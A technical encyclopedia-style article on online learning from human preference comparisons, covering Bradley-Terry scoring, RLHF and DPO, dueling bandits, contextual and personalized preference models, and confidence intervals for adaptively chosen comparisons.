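# Online learning from human preference feedback with uncertainty estimation

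## What the learner sees, estimates and decides

Online learning from human preference feedback trains a machine-learning system on people's choices between alternatives while those choices are still coming in. Today it is used mainly for language models. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Software estimates people's preferences from many such picks and adjusts the language model towards answers that do well under that estimate. The adjusted model then produces the next pair of answers. Uncertainty estimation is useful because human judgement is slow and costs money, and some comparisons are far more informative than others. With a usable measure of its own uncertainty, the system can request comparisons whose results will change the estimate.

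### One turn of the loop

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model with nine billion parameters this way in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). One of their prompts quotes a remark that about a fifth of water intake comes from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers, and asks whether the sentiment is negative or positive. If the model produces the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", the learner can infer almost nothing about what people want from the judge's choice. The model can also produce "positive" and "Neutral." These answers differ in substance, so the judge's choice between them will change the learner's estimate.

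Their loop runs in batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses, the software selects two, and the judge chooses between them. The 64 choices adjust the *reward model*, a network that scores any response to a given prompt. The reward model in turn adjusts the *policy*, which is the language model viewed as a rule for producing responses. The next 64 prompts go to the adjusted policy. In these experiments, a second reward model simulated the judge. The team had built it on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human feedback.

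Each comparison yields only a single binary answer. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that this answer leaves out how strongly the judge preferred the winner and why. However, people can make comparisons reliably. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on human choices between short video clips, and found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent absolute scores.

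### From choices to scores

To improve a policy, the learner needs a quantity it can push upwards, and a pile of binary answers is not yet such a quantity. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

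$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the difference in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other. Because only gaps matter, adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and no amount of data can determine the absolute level.

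Fitting the scores is a matter of maximum likelihood: the learner looks for the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. In practice it minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability,

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the judge chose, $y_l$ the one the judge rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function from the formula above. Say the current scores put response A one point ahead of B. If the judge picks A, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If the judge picks B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the gap is nearly three times as large, since its size is one minus the probability that the model had given to the choice actually made (0.27 against 0.73). With a hundred judgements of the same pair, 73 of them for A, the best-fitting gap would be almost exactly 1.

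Nobody collects a hundred judgements per pair, though. In the DeepMind experiments every prompt was unique, so the network has to generalize from each pair to similar ones. It can do this because it starts as a copy of the language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which developers add one linear layer on top of the fine-tuned language model to output a single number.

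The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and practitioners have modified it from the start. Under the plain model, a judge almost never picks the worse response when the gap between the two is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought that real judges make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that the judge chooses at random. This caps every predicted probability at 0.95.

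### From scores to a changed language model

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to score as high as possible. That goes wrong, because the reward model is only reliable for text of the kind on which people gave their judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, therefore maximizes the score minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

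Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the language model before this training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and average this over responses the policy writes. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

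The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so an error in that one-point difference affects nearly everything the model writes. Asghari and colleagues vary the method by penalizing distance from a running average of the policy's recent parameters.

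Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the exact solution to express the scores in terms of the best policy. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, $r(x,y)$ equals $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between responses to one prompt, so the unknown term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put this expression into the likelihood above and trained the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy ranks the two incorrectly.

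### Where the compared responses come from

In *offline* collection, the starting model writes all the responses and judges label them before training begins. DPO as first published learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected this way. In *periodic* collection, the learner stops at intervals to gather new comparisons with the improved policy. Asghari and colleagues did this every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, each time retraining the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the comparisons gathered so far. In *online* collection, the policy changes after every batch, 64 comparisons in their case, and the new policy writes the next responses.

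Christiano and colleagues found a weakness of offline collection in the game of Pong. They trained a reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, when the player was still close to random, and then let the player maximize that fixed reward. The comparisons used simulated labels computed from the true game score. Some of the resulting players learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and kept up endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the game because its training comparisons lacked situations that the early player never reached. A language model can similarly drift into styles of answer that no judge has yet compared, and the direct way to check whether the reward estimate still holds there is to compare the current policy's own responses.

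*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem about *coverage*, which is how well the responses that a policy samples vary along the dimensions that matter for the ideal policy. When coverage is poor, most comparisons provide little useful information. Kim and colleagues show that each sufficiently large batch moves the policy to a region with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. A learner restricted to the initial policy's responses needs a number of comparisons that grows, in the worst case, as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when the tolerated error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For online DPO the number grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes a hundred times as much data for the offline learner and twice as much for the online learner. The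 proof assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the policy has a simple linear form, so these rates may not hold for a commercial chatbot. Kim and colleagues also show that a sampler designed before training can converge in two rounds, which suggests that the gain comes from informative pairs and that constant updating is only one way to get them.

The experimental results are less clear-cut, partly because "online" can mean fresh responses, fresh judgements or both. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gave its online learner only fresh responses. It ranked them with a preference model trained on the same fixed dataset that the offline learner used, so no new information about people came in. Online training still performed better on all four datasets at equal KL divergence from the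 starting model, as judged by a separate "golden" preference model. Neither more diverse data nor better-written responses in the offline data convincingly explained the gap, but the offline learner did improve when its data was closer to the policy it started from.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO to a separate reward model. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates new responses and normally uses such a model to label them, while offline DPO has none. In their tests on small language models, again with a simulated judge, the reward model predicted preferences between newly generated responses more accurately than the DPO policy did. When they used such a model to soften the labels in a fixed dataset, offline training matched iterative DPO in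 about 42% less time. These results are in some tension with Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that how well a policy classifies pairs has little relation to how well it writes, although a policy's accuracy is different from the quality of the model that teaches it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) adds evidence that the kind of responses DPO needs changes during training.

There is a good case for fresh responses, but the size of their advantage is uncertain, and all of these head-to-head measurements used simulated judges. Fully online collection also needs a judge available throughout training, so *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) compromises by generating one batch from the current policy before training resumes and mixing it with older data.

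### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction of 0.5 for a pair of responses can mean that people are split between them or that the learner's estimate is highly uncertain. This difference is crucial for choosing the next question, but a single reward model outputs 0.5 in both cases.

Imagine instead two reward models that fit the data so far equally well. For one pair of responses, both predict a probability of 0.5 that a judge will choose A. They agree that the choice is a coin toss, as it might be for two paraphrases of the same sentence. For another pair, one model predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, perhaps because the comparisons so far fit a taste for brevity as well as a taste for detail. The average is again 0.5. Write the judge's choice as 1 for A and 0 for B, and its variance is 0.25 for both pairs. But the variance has two parts:

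$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{choice}) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The average of $p(1-p)$ over the models is the *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the learner knew which model was right. The variance of $p$ across the models is the *epistemic* uncertainty, the disagreement that more comparisons would remove. If both models predict 0.5, the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16.

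Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps show which pair the learner can learn more from by getting another judgement. For the pair of paraphrases, the judge's choice is equally probable under both models, so it doesn't help tell them apart. For the disputed pair, a choice of A raises the probability of the model that predicted 0.9 from one half to nine tenths. The average prediction moves to 0.82, and the epistemic part falls from 0.16 to about 0.06. The aleatoric part stays at 0.09 and would still be 0.09 after a thousand judgements.

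Asghari and colleagues use this variance of $p$, computed over an ensemble of a hundred small networks, to pick which two of the sixteen responses go to the judge. But if all the networks share a mistake, their predictions agree, the epistemic part comes out near zero, and the learner treats a wrong estimate as reliable.

### What counts as doing well

Theorists study the loop as a *dueling bandit*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees the result of that option only. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) set out a version in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. The journal version gives the taste of food and the quality of search results as examples of things that have no natural scale but that people can easily compare. In a *contextual* dueling bandit, the learner also sees a context, such as the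 prompt, before it picks.

The usual measure is *regret*, the score lost by the learner's choices compared with the best ones. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the version for duels between two options. Suppose the best option beats a rival 70% of the time, 0.2 above an even chance. Showing the best option against the rival adds 0.2 to the regret, and showing the rival against itself adds 0.4. Showing the best option against itself adds nothing but gives the learner no information, so the learner has to accept some regret to find out which option is best. With $K$ options and a smallest gap of $\Delta$, the lowest achievable total over $n$ rounds is of order $(K/\Delta)\log n$. Regret therefore grows more and more slowly, and the total is larger when the gap is small. When there is a context, the learner is compared with the best policy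 (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*), since the best option may differ from one prompt to the next.

Regret is the right measure when the people judging the responses also have to rely on them, as users of a search engine do. Paid annotators do not mind a bad response, so there the developer cares about the final policy and how many comparisons it took to learn. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) calls this number of comparisons the sample complexity. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) likewise distinguishes the accuracy of the option finally returned from the regret accumulated during learning. Asghari and colleagues also evaluate the final policy, comparing its responses to 1,000 unseen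 prompts with those of the starting model.

A developer may also want a reliable estimate, with a valid margin of error, of how often people prefer a new model to the old one, for example. Low regret does not guarantee this. A learner designed for low regret soon stops showing responses that look poor, so its estimates of their scores remain imprecise. Earlier results also determine which data it collects, so the standard formulas for confidence intervals are not automatically valid.

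### Early history

Bradley and Terry wrote about the design of experiments, decades before researchers used their formula to train neural networks. Jiang and colleagues trace learning from human advice to an agent in the 1990s that took instructions in a programming language. Agents that learned from numerical rewards given by people followed in the 2000s, and reinforcement learning from comparisons came after that.

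The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues already had nearly every part of the modern loop. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 of these choices, simulated robots came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward on most tasks. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, except in one case where they did better because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. With 900 choices, which the researchers made in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function.

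Christiano and colleagues' system also estimated uncertainty. It trained three reward models on different resamplings of the data, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. In their tests with simulated labels, it led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks. By 2022, researchers had applied the reward model and the KL penalty to large language models, but the practice of choosing which pairs to show people did not spread as widely. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues still described a fixed offline batch of preference data as the typical case.

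## How the prompt and other context enter the preference model

The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into a probability, but it doesn't specify what the scores depend on. In the simplest case, every option has one fixed score, like a chess player's rating. Chatbot Arena's overall leaderboard ranks language models this way, using votes from website visitors who type a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers. One score per model is enough only if the better model is better on every prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated from the Arena's votes that OpenAI's o1-mini is much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

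### Two prompts, two rankings

In an invented example, model A scores 2 and model B scores 1 on arithmetic prompts, while A scores 0 and B scores 1.5 on story prompts. A then wins 73% of the votes on arithmetic and 18% on stories. If half of the prompts are of each kind, A wins 46% overall, and a learner with one score per model puts A 0.17 points behind B. It predicts that A will win 46% of the votes on either kind of prompt, which is more than 25 percentage points off for both. More votes from the same mix of prompts reduce its uncertainty without correcting this error. If it answers every prompt with B, it scores one point less than it could on each arithmetic prompt. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts, since the same model A wins 62% of the votes against B when 80% of the prompts are arithmetic.

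Building a separate ranking for each kind of prompt takes a lot of votes. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a database query language, which makes up 0.6% of the Arena's prompts. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, so the site would have to collect around a million votes in total. A ranking for one type of SQL query would require even more. The learner therefore has to use votes on one prompt to predict votes on another, and the main ways of building a contextual preference model differ in what they carry over from one prompt to another.

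### One vector for all responses

The most economical construction describes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ together by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ and gives each number a weight. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, use it for their linear learner:

$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y), \qquad P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\theta^\top[\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)]\big)$$

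The learner estimates the same weights $\theta$ from every comparison, so it can score responses that no judge has seen. This is necessary for language models because nearly every response they generate is new.

If $\phi$ lists facts about the prompt and facts about the response separately, the prompt has no effect on how the learner ranks responses. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt features cancel in the difference between their feature vectors. The prompt matters only through features that combine it with the response, such as "the response shows its working and the prompt is arithmetic". With a positive weight on that feature and a negative weight on its counterpart for stories, the model would favour shown working in arithmetic and penalise it in stories. If the designer leaves a combination out of $\phi$, the model can't express it, however many comparisons it learns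 from.

### A separate vector for each option

When the options form a short fixed list, the learner can give each of them its own weights. In *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a vector $c$ describes the context and option $i$ has a vector $\theta_i$:

$$P(i \succ j\mid c)=\sigma\big(c^\top\theta_i-c^\top\theta_j\big)$$

If $c=(1,0)$ for the arithmetic prompt and $c=(0,1)$ for the story, the two invented models are $\theta_A=(2,0)$ and $\theta_B=(1,1.5)$, and no one has to think of the right combined feature in advance. Lu and colleagues used this construction to rank language models on questions about medical anatomy.

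A vote about A on one prompt now helps predict how well A does on similar prompts, but options share no weights, so a newly released model's weights must be learned from scratch even if it is a slightly larger version of an old model. With 130 models and 1,000 context features, there are 130,000 weights to learn. The construction is useless when the options are individual responses, because each response occurs only once. It is also linear in $c$, so it can't represent a model that excels only at prompts that are both long and mathematical, unless $c$ contains that combination.

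Frick and colleagues used a language model to compute $c$. They took a pretrained model, replaced its output layer with a linear layer that has one output per ranked model, and trained the whole network on up to 1.5 million human votes covering 130 models. The last layer is the formula above, and the rest of the network computes the context features from the prompt. On 41,507 held-out votes, this model improved on a single ranking by several times as much as the single ranking improved on a coin toss.

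They also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and entered it on the Arena as a single model. The best version scored 1389, while the strongest model it could choose from scored 1364. On the Arena's scale, a 25-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of direct votes. The gain is modest, but it came from real visitors' votes, and the router had no abilities that its component models lacked. Because the network's only input is the prompt, it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one by the same model.

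### Kernels and Gaussian processes

A designer who can't list the right features may still be able to measure how similar two cases are. Kernel methods start from such a measure: $k(a,b)$ is large when $a$ and $b$, each a prompt with a response, resemble each other. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) builds from it a "dueling kernel", which measures similarity between pairs. The usual form of such a kernel follows from taking differences of scores:

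$$K\big((a,b),(a',b')\big)=k(a,a')-k(a,b')-k(b,a')+k(b,b')$$

The learner predicts the gap between $a$ and $b$ as a weighted sum over all past comparisons, $\sum_s \alpha_s K\big((a,b),(a_s,b_s)\big)$, and fits the weights $\alpha_s$ to the recorded choices.

Suppose an old comparison and a new one both concern percentages, and in each, one response shows its working while the other gives only the number. If the similarity is 0.8 between the two worked responses, 0.8 between the two bare ones, and 0.1 between a worked response and a bare one, then $K=0.8-0.1-0.1+0.8=1.4$. An old vote for the worked response therefore raises the predicted probability that the new worked response is preferred. Swapping the order of the new pair gives $-1.4$, as it should. If the old comparison was instead about a horror story and all four similarities are near zero, $K$ is near zero and the old vote has almost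 no effect. A prompt unlike any in the data gets a prediction near 50%.

A Gaussian process uses the same kernel as the covariance between unknown scores, which gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Both methods are limited because the designer fixes the similarity in advance. If $k$ treats two prompts as close because they share words, preferences observed for one affect predictions for the other, whether or not people judge them alike. The sum also gains a term with every comparison.

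Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Neural Dueling Bandits* that Gaussian processes are not expressive enough for highly complex scores. This is overstated, because with many common kernels a Gaussian process can approximate any continuous function given enough data. The practical problem is how much data it needs when the kernel is poorly chosen.

### Features from a neural network

A neural network can learn the features. In the cautious version, the designer freezes a trained language model, uses the input to its last layer as an embedding $e(x,y)$, and fits only a weight vector $w$, so that $r(x,y)=w^\top e(x,y)$. Lu and colleagues suggest the same source for their context vector. Statistical methods for linear models still apply, and the learner can generalize between cases with similar embeddings. However, it cannot learn distinctions that the embedding does not preserve.

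In the more ambitious version, called a *neural dueling bandit*, the learner trains the network throughout. Verma and colleagues feed a vector describing both context and option into a fully connected network $h$ and set $r(x,y)=h(\phi(x,y);\theta)$. Before each new comparison, they fit $\theta$ to all past choices using the usual logistic loss plus a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. Their main theorem bounds the error in the estimated difference between two scores, since comparisons provide information only about differences.

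The theorem holds for extremely wide networks. One of its error terms grows with the number of comparisons $t$ as $t^{4/3}$ and shrinks with the width $m$ slightly more slowly than $m^{-1/6}$. Verma and colleagues need this term to fall to the order of $1/t$. With the other constants held fixed, that requires a width of at least the order of $t^{14}$, or $10^{42}$ units per layer for a thousand comparisons. At such widths, training barely changes the individual weights, and the network behaves like a kernel method whose kernel was fixed when training started. The proof therefore covers networks that do not learn features, although feature learning was the reason for using a network. The paper's experiments use modest synthetic problems, so they don't establish how well the method works with people.

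*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) introduced a compromise for numerical rewards, in which the hidden layers learn the features and the learner tracks uncertainty only in the last, linear layer. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) applies this to comparisons and retrains the hidden layers only at intervals. In a small network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the covariance matrix for all 12,100 weights (ignoring constant terms) has 146 million entries, while the matrix for the last layer has 10,000. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) uses a neural reward estimate to choose both the prompts and the responses that go to judges.

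### What comparisons can't determine

In the separate-vector model, adding the same vector $v$ to every option's weights changes every score by $c^\top v$. The differences between scores stay the same, and so do the predicted preferences. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore fit any data equally well, which statisticians call an identifiability problem, and the designer has to pick one set by convention.

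Lu and colleagues require the vectors to sum to zero. For the two invented models, this gives $\theta_A=(0.5,-0.75)$ and $\theta_B=(-0.5,0.75)$. Another common convention sets the first option to zero, as the code published with *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) does for ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. This gives $\theta_A=(0,0)$ and $\theta_B=(-1,1.5)$. Under both conventions, the gap between the models is 1 on arithmetic and 1.5 on stories.

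The convention affects how to read the numbers. In the second version, A's weights have no margin of error because the designer set them, and B's margin of error is for the difference between the two models' weights. A weight of 0.75 for model B on stories can be interpreted only if one knows what zero represents. With joint features, the comparisons cannot determine the weight of any feature that is equal for both responses, such as the length of the prompt.

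Determining the absolute level of the scores requires a different kind of feedback. Arena visitors can also vote "tie (both bad)", which Frick and colleagues model by adding a hypothetical third, bad model with a fixed score of zero. The probability of a "both bad" vote is then $1/(1+e^{s_A}+e^{s_B})$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores. This probability is 33% if both models score 0 and 6% if both score 2. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula gives each model a 50% chance of winning in both cases.

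### Why contexts have to vary

A convention does not help when the data are too uniform. Suppose the long prompts in the data are exactly the programming prompts. The learner can then add 5 to an option's weight for "long" and subtract 5 from its weight for "programming" without changing any prediction about the data. But the option's score will be off by 5 points on the first long prompt about something else.

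Formally, Lu and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $cc^\top$ stays above some positive constant. This matrix records how strongly each combination of context features varies, and its smallest eigenvalue measures the variation of the combination that varies least. In the example it is zero. In the shared-vector model, the relevant quantity is the difference $\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, and Wang and colleagues track information with a matrix built up from these differences. Varied prompts are therefore not enough, because the two responses must also differ in the features being learned. For example, if they always have the same length, the learner can't find out whether people prefer long responses.

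A learner that chooses its own comparisons tends to show each option in the contexts where that option looks best, so it learns less about the option elsewhere. If a model appears mostly on poetry prompts, its weights for programming remain uncertain. Lu and colleagues, whose two-stage ranking method favours the apparent best option, therefore also assume that the contexts vary enough within the region where each option is truly the best. This condition fails if any option is never the best, which is surely the case for some models on a leaderboard of 130. The condition may be stronger than the method requires, though, because the method draws the second option in each comparison at random and so keeps collecting some data on weak options.

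### The judge as part of the context

People disagree about the same pair of responses, and some of that disagreement correlates with facts about them that a developer can record. The best-known public dataset of this kind is PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language model responses in 2023. *Drift* (2025) shows part of one participant's record: a woman aged 45 to 54, divorced or separated, working full-time, Christian, who uses language models every day. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that another dataset, Community, has fewer facts about each person but includes political stance.

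Formally, the learner only has to add a description $u$ of the judge and estimate $r(x,y,u)$. But as in the shared-vector model, terms that are the same for both responses cancel, so a judge's age has no effect unless it interacts with a feature of the response. Recorded facts about a judge can also predict preferences poorly. *Drift* warns that a participant's stated profile may not match the preferences behind their ratings.

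The alternative is to learn each person's taste from that person's own judgements, but each person supplies little data. *PEBS* (2026) extracted 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 PRISM participants, about 19 per person. Nineteen binary answers contain at most 19 bits of information, far too little to fit a separate vector of a thousand weights. A single seven-billion-parameter reward model, trained on pooled comparisons, predicted 64% of the choices made by people who were not in its training data. *PEBS* leaves that model unchanged and only adjusts its scores to each rater, pulling the adjustment towards the average when there is little data from that rater. It still requires at least six observations from a person.

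More ambitious methods give each person a few weights on components that everyone shares. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested one of these on the people it was meant for. Each participant $i$ has an embedding

$$e_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}V_k,$$

where the components $V_k$ are common to all participants and only the $K$ weights $w_{ik}$ are personal. The software places the embedding in front of the prompt as ten artificial tokens. Training uses a version of DPO that mixes two losses, one with the participant's own embedding and one with a generic embedding, which then serves for newcomers.

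Two years after PRISM, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, came back. In each of four conversations, they typed one prompt and saw answers from four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the personal embeddings. The fourth was a Llama model given a written description of the participant, either demographic facts alone or those facts with a summary of past preferences.

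Participants picked the model with personal embeddings 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the standard model 22.0% and the model with the written description 17.7%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Most of the gain therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and the extra gain from knowing the individual was borderline statistically significant. After longer conversations, participants rated the model with personal embeddings 1.5 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale.

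Written descriptions did poorly partly because the answers based on them were the shortest, and every additional 100 characters in a first answer went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. Once Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The advantage of personal embeddings over the standard model remained after the same correction. The pooled model may also do some personalizing, because people's prompts reveal something about them. The study used small models and spent about an hour with each participant, but it is the best available test on real people. It suggests that recorded facts about a judge add little to what the judge's prompts and past choices already provide.

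Many personalization results rest on weaker evidence. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes people by weights on shared reward components, and its PRISM test used about 110,000 comparisons produced by GPT-4o role-playing the participants. Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it named that person's favourite 40% of the time, whereas participants' own ratings agreed with their first choice 69% of the time. The simulation also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, the reverse of the human ranking. A simulated judge that is wrong about individuals this often is poorly suited to measuring a benefit as small as the one people showed. Unrecorded differences between judges need other methods, which belong with the discussion of the Bradley-Terry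 model's failures.

### Context that arrives after the choice

Some facts that affect a judgement become known only after the learner has chosen. A customer's opinion of a delivered meal depends on the cuisine, which the learner knows beforehand, and on the temperature of the food when it arrives, which the learner does not. In *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, Oh (2026) calls facts of the second kind *post-serving context* and extends the idea, first developed for numerical rewards, to comparisons. For a language model, an example would be whether the code in a response runs.

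Let $c_i$ be what the learner knows about option $i$ in advance and $v_i$ what it finds out later. The score is linear in both, and the later part is predictable up to random noise:

$$r_i=\theta^\top c_i+\eta^\top v_i, \qquad v_i=g(c_i)+\text{noise}$$

The learner keeps an estimate $\hat g$ of the function $g$. Before choosing, it fills in the missing $v_i$ with $\hat g(c_i)$ and scores the options as usual. Afterwards it observes the true $v_i$ for the two options it chose and uses these values to improve $\hat g$ and refit $\theta$ and $\eta$.

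Refitting with the observed values keeps the learner from attributing a preference to the wrong cause. Suppose restaurant A's food is one point better than B's, every ten minutes of waiting subtracts one point, and the learner predicts equal waits. A's meal arrives twenty minutes after B's, and the customer prefers B. With the predicted waits, this outcome had a probability of 27%, so the learner would sharply lower its estimate of A's food. With the actual waits, the gap was $1-2=-1$ and the outcome had a probability of 73%, so the correction is much smaller.

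Prediction errors still add to the regret, because the learner chooses before it knows $v_i$. If the error of $\hat g$ shrinks with the number of rounds $t$ as $t^{-a}$, Oh shows that it adds a term of order $T^{1-a}$ to the regret over $T$ rounds. When $g$ is easy to learn, $a=1/2$ and this term grows like $\sqrt{T}$, no faster than the rest of the regret. When $a=1/4$, it grows like $T^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{T}$. The proof takes this rate of shrinkage from predictors trained on independent samples, but the learner sees $v_i$ only for options it has picked, so its prediction errors could shrink more slowly.

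Oh's main experiments are simulations with ten options, ten known features and invented functions $g$ that a small neural network had to learn. Oh's method had the lowest regret, even when the competing methods could also learn $g$. The simulations also included late and falsified votes, which the method was built to resist, so they don't show how much the later context helps on its own. Oh assumes that this context arrives promptly even if the vote is late, and leaves delays in both to future work.

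## Confidence intervals when the learner chooses its own comparisons

If a fitted linear model puts response A 0.8 points ahead of response B, the developer can rely on that order when the margin of error is 0.2, but not when it is 1.5. Textbook formulas for the margin apply when the comparisons are fixed in advance, but an online learner chooses each comparison based on earlier answers. Lu and colleagues, whose contextual model for ranking a fixed list of options appeared in the previous section, designed their method to give valid intervals when comparisons are chosen this way.

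### From the likelihood to an interval

Take the model in which one list of weights $\theta$ scores every response. For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i=\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$ be the predicted probability that the judge picks it. The maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ at which the slope of the log-likelihood is zero:

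$$\sum_i (o_i-p_i)\,z_i=0$$

If the only feature is length and the first response is always one unit longer, the equation requires the predicted number of wins for the longer response to equal the actual number.

The precision of the estimate depends on how fast the left side changes as the weights move. The *information matrix* measures this:

$$I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top$$

The model is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out, so standard theory applies. With enough independent comparisons, the estimate is approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance $I^{-1}$. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, a 95% interval for the score difference is therefore

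$$\hat\theta^\top z \pm 1.96\sqrt{z^\top I^{-1}z}.$$

The true $p_i$ are unknown, so in practice the software uses the estimated ones.

Suppose the learner has 100 comparisons in which the two options differ by one unit on a single feature, and the judges are evenly split. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the information, for a total of 25, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{25}=0.20$. The interval of $0\pm0.39$ corresponds to a preference share between 40% and 60%.

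With more than one feature, the margin also depends on which pair the developer asks about. Suppose the first response is one unit longer and one unit more detailed in 100 comparisons, and only one unit longer in another 20, all at even odds. The margin is then 0.39 for a new pair that differs by one unit in both length and detail, and 0.88 for a pair that differs by one unit in length alone. It rises to 1.8 when one response is a unit longer but a unit less detailed, because the data contain much less evidence about how people trade length for detail than about the combined effect of the two.

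### The cost of near-certain choices

If the true gap is 3 instead of 0, judges pick the better response 95% of the time, $p(1-p)$ falls to 0.045, and 100 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.47. Bringing the standard error back to 0.20 would take about 550 comparisons, or about 3,800 if the gap were 5. The expected number of wins out of 100 is 95 for a gap of 3 and 98 for a gap of 4, so it is hard to distinguish the two gaps from 100 comparisons.

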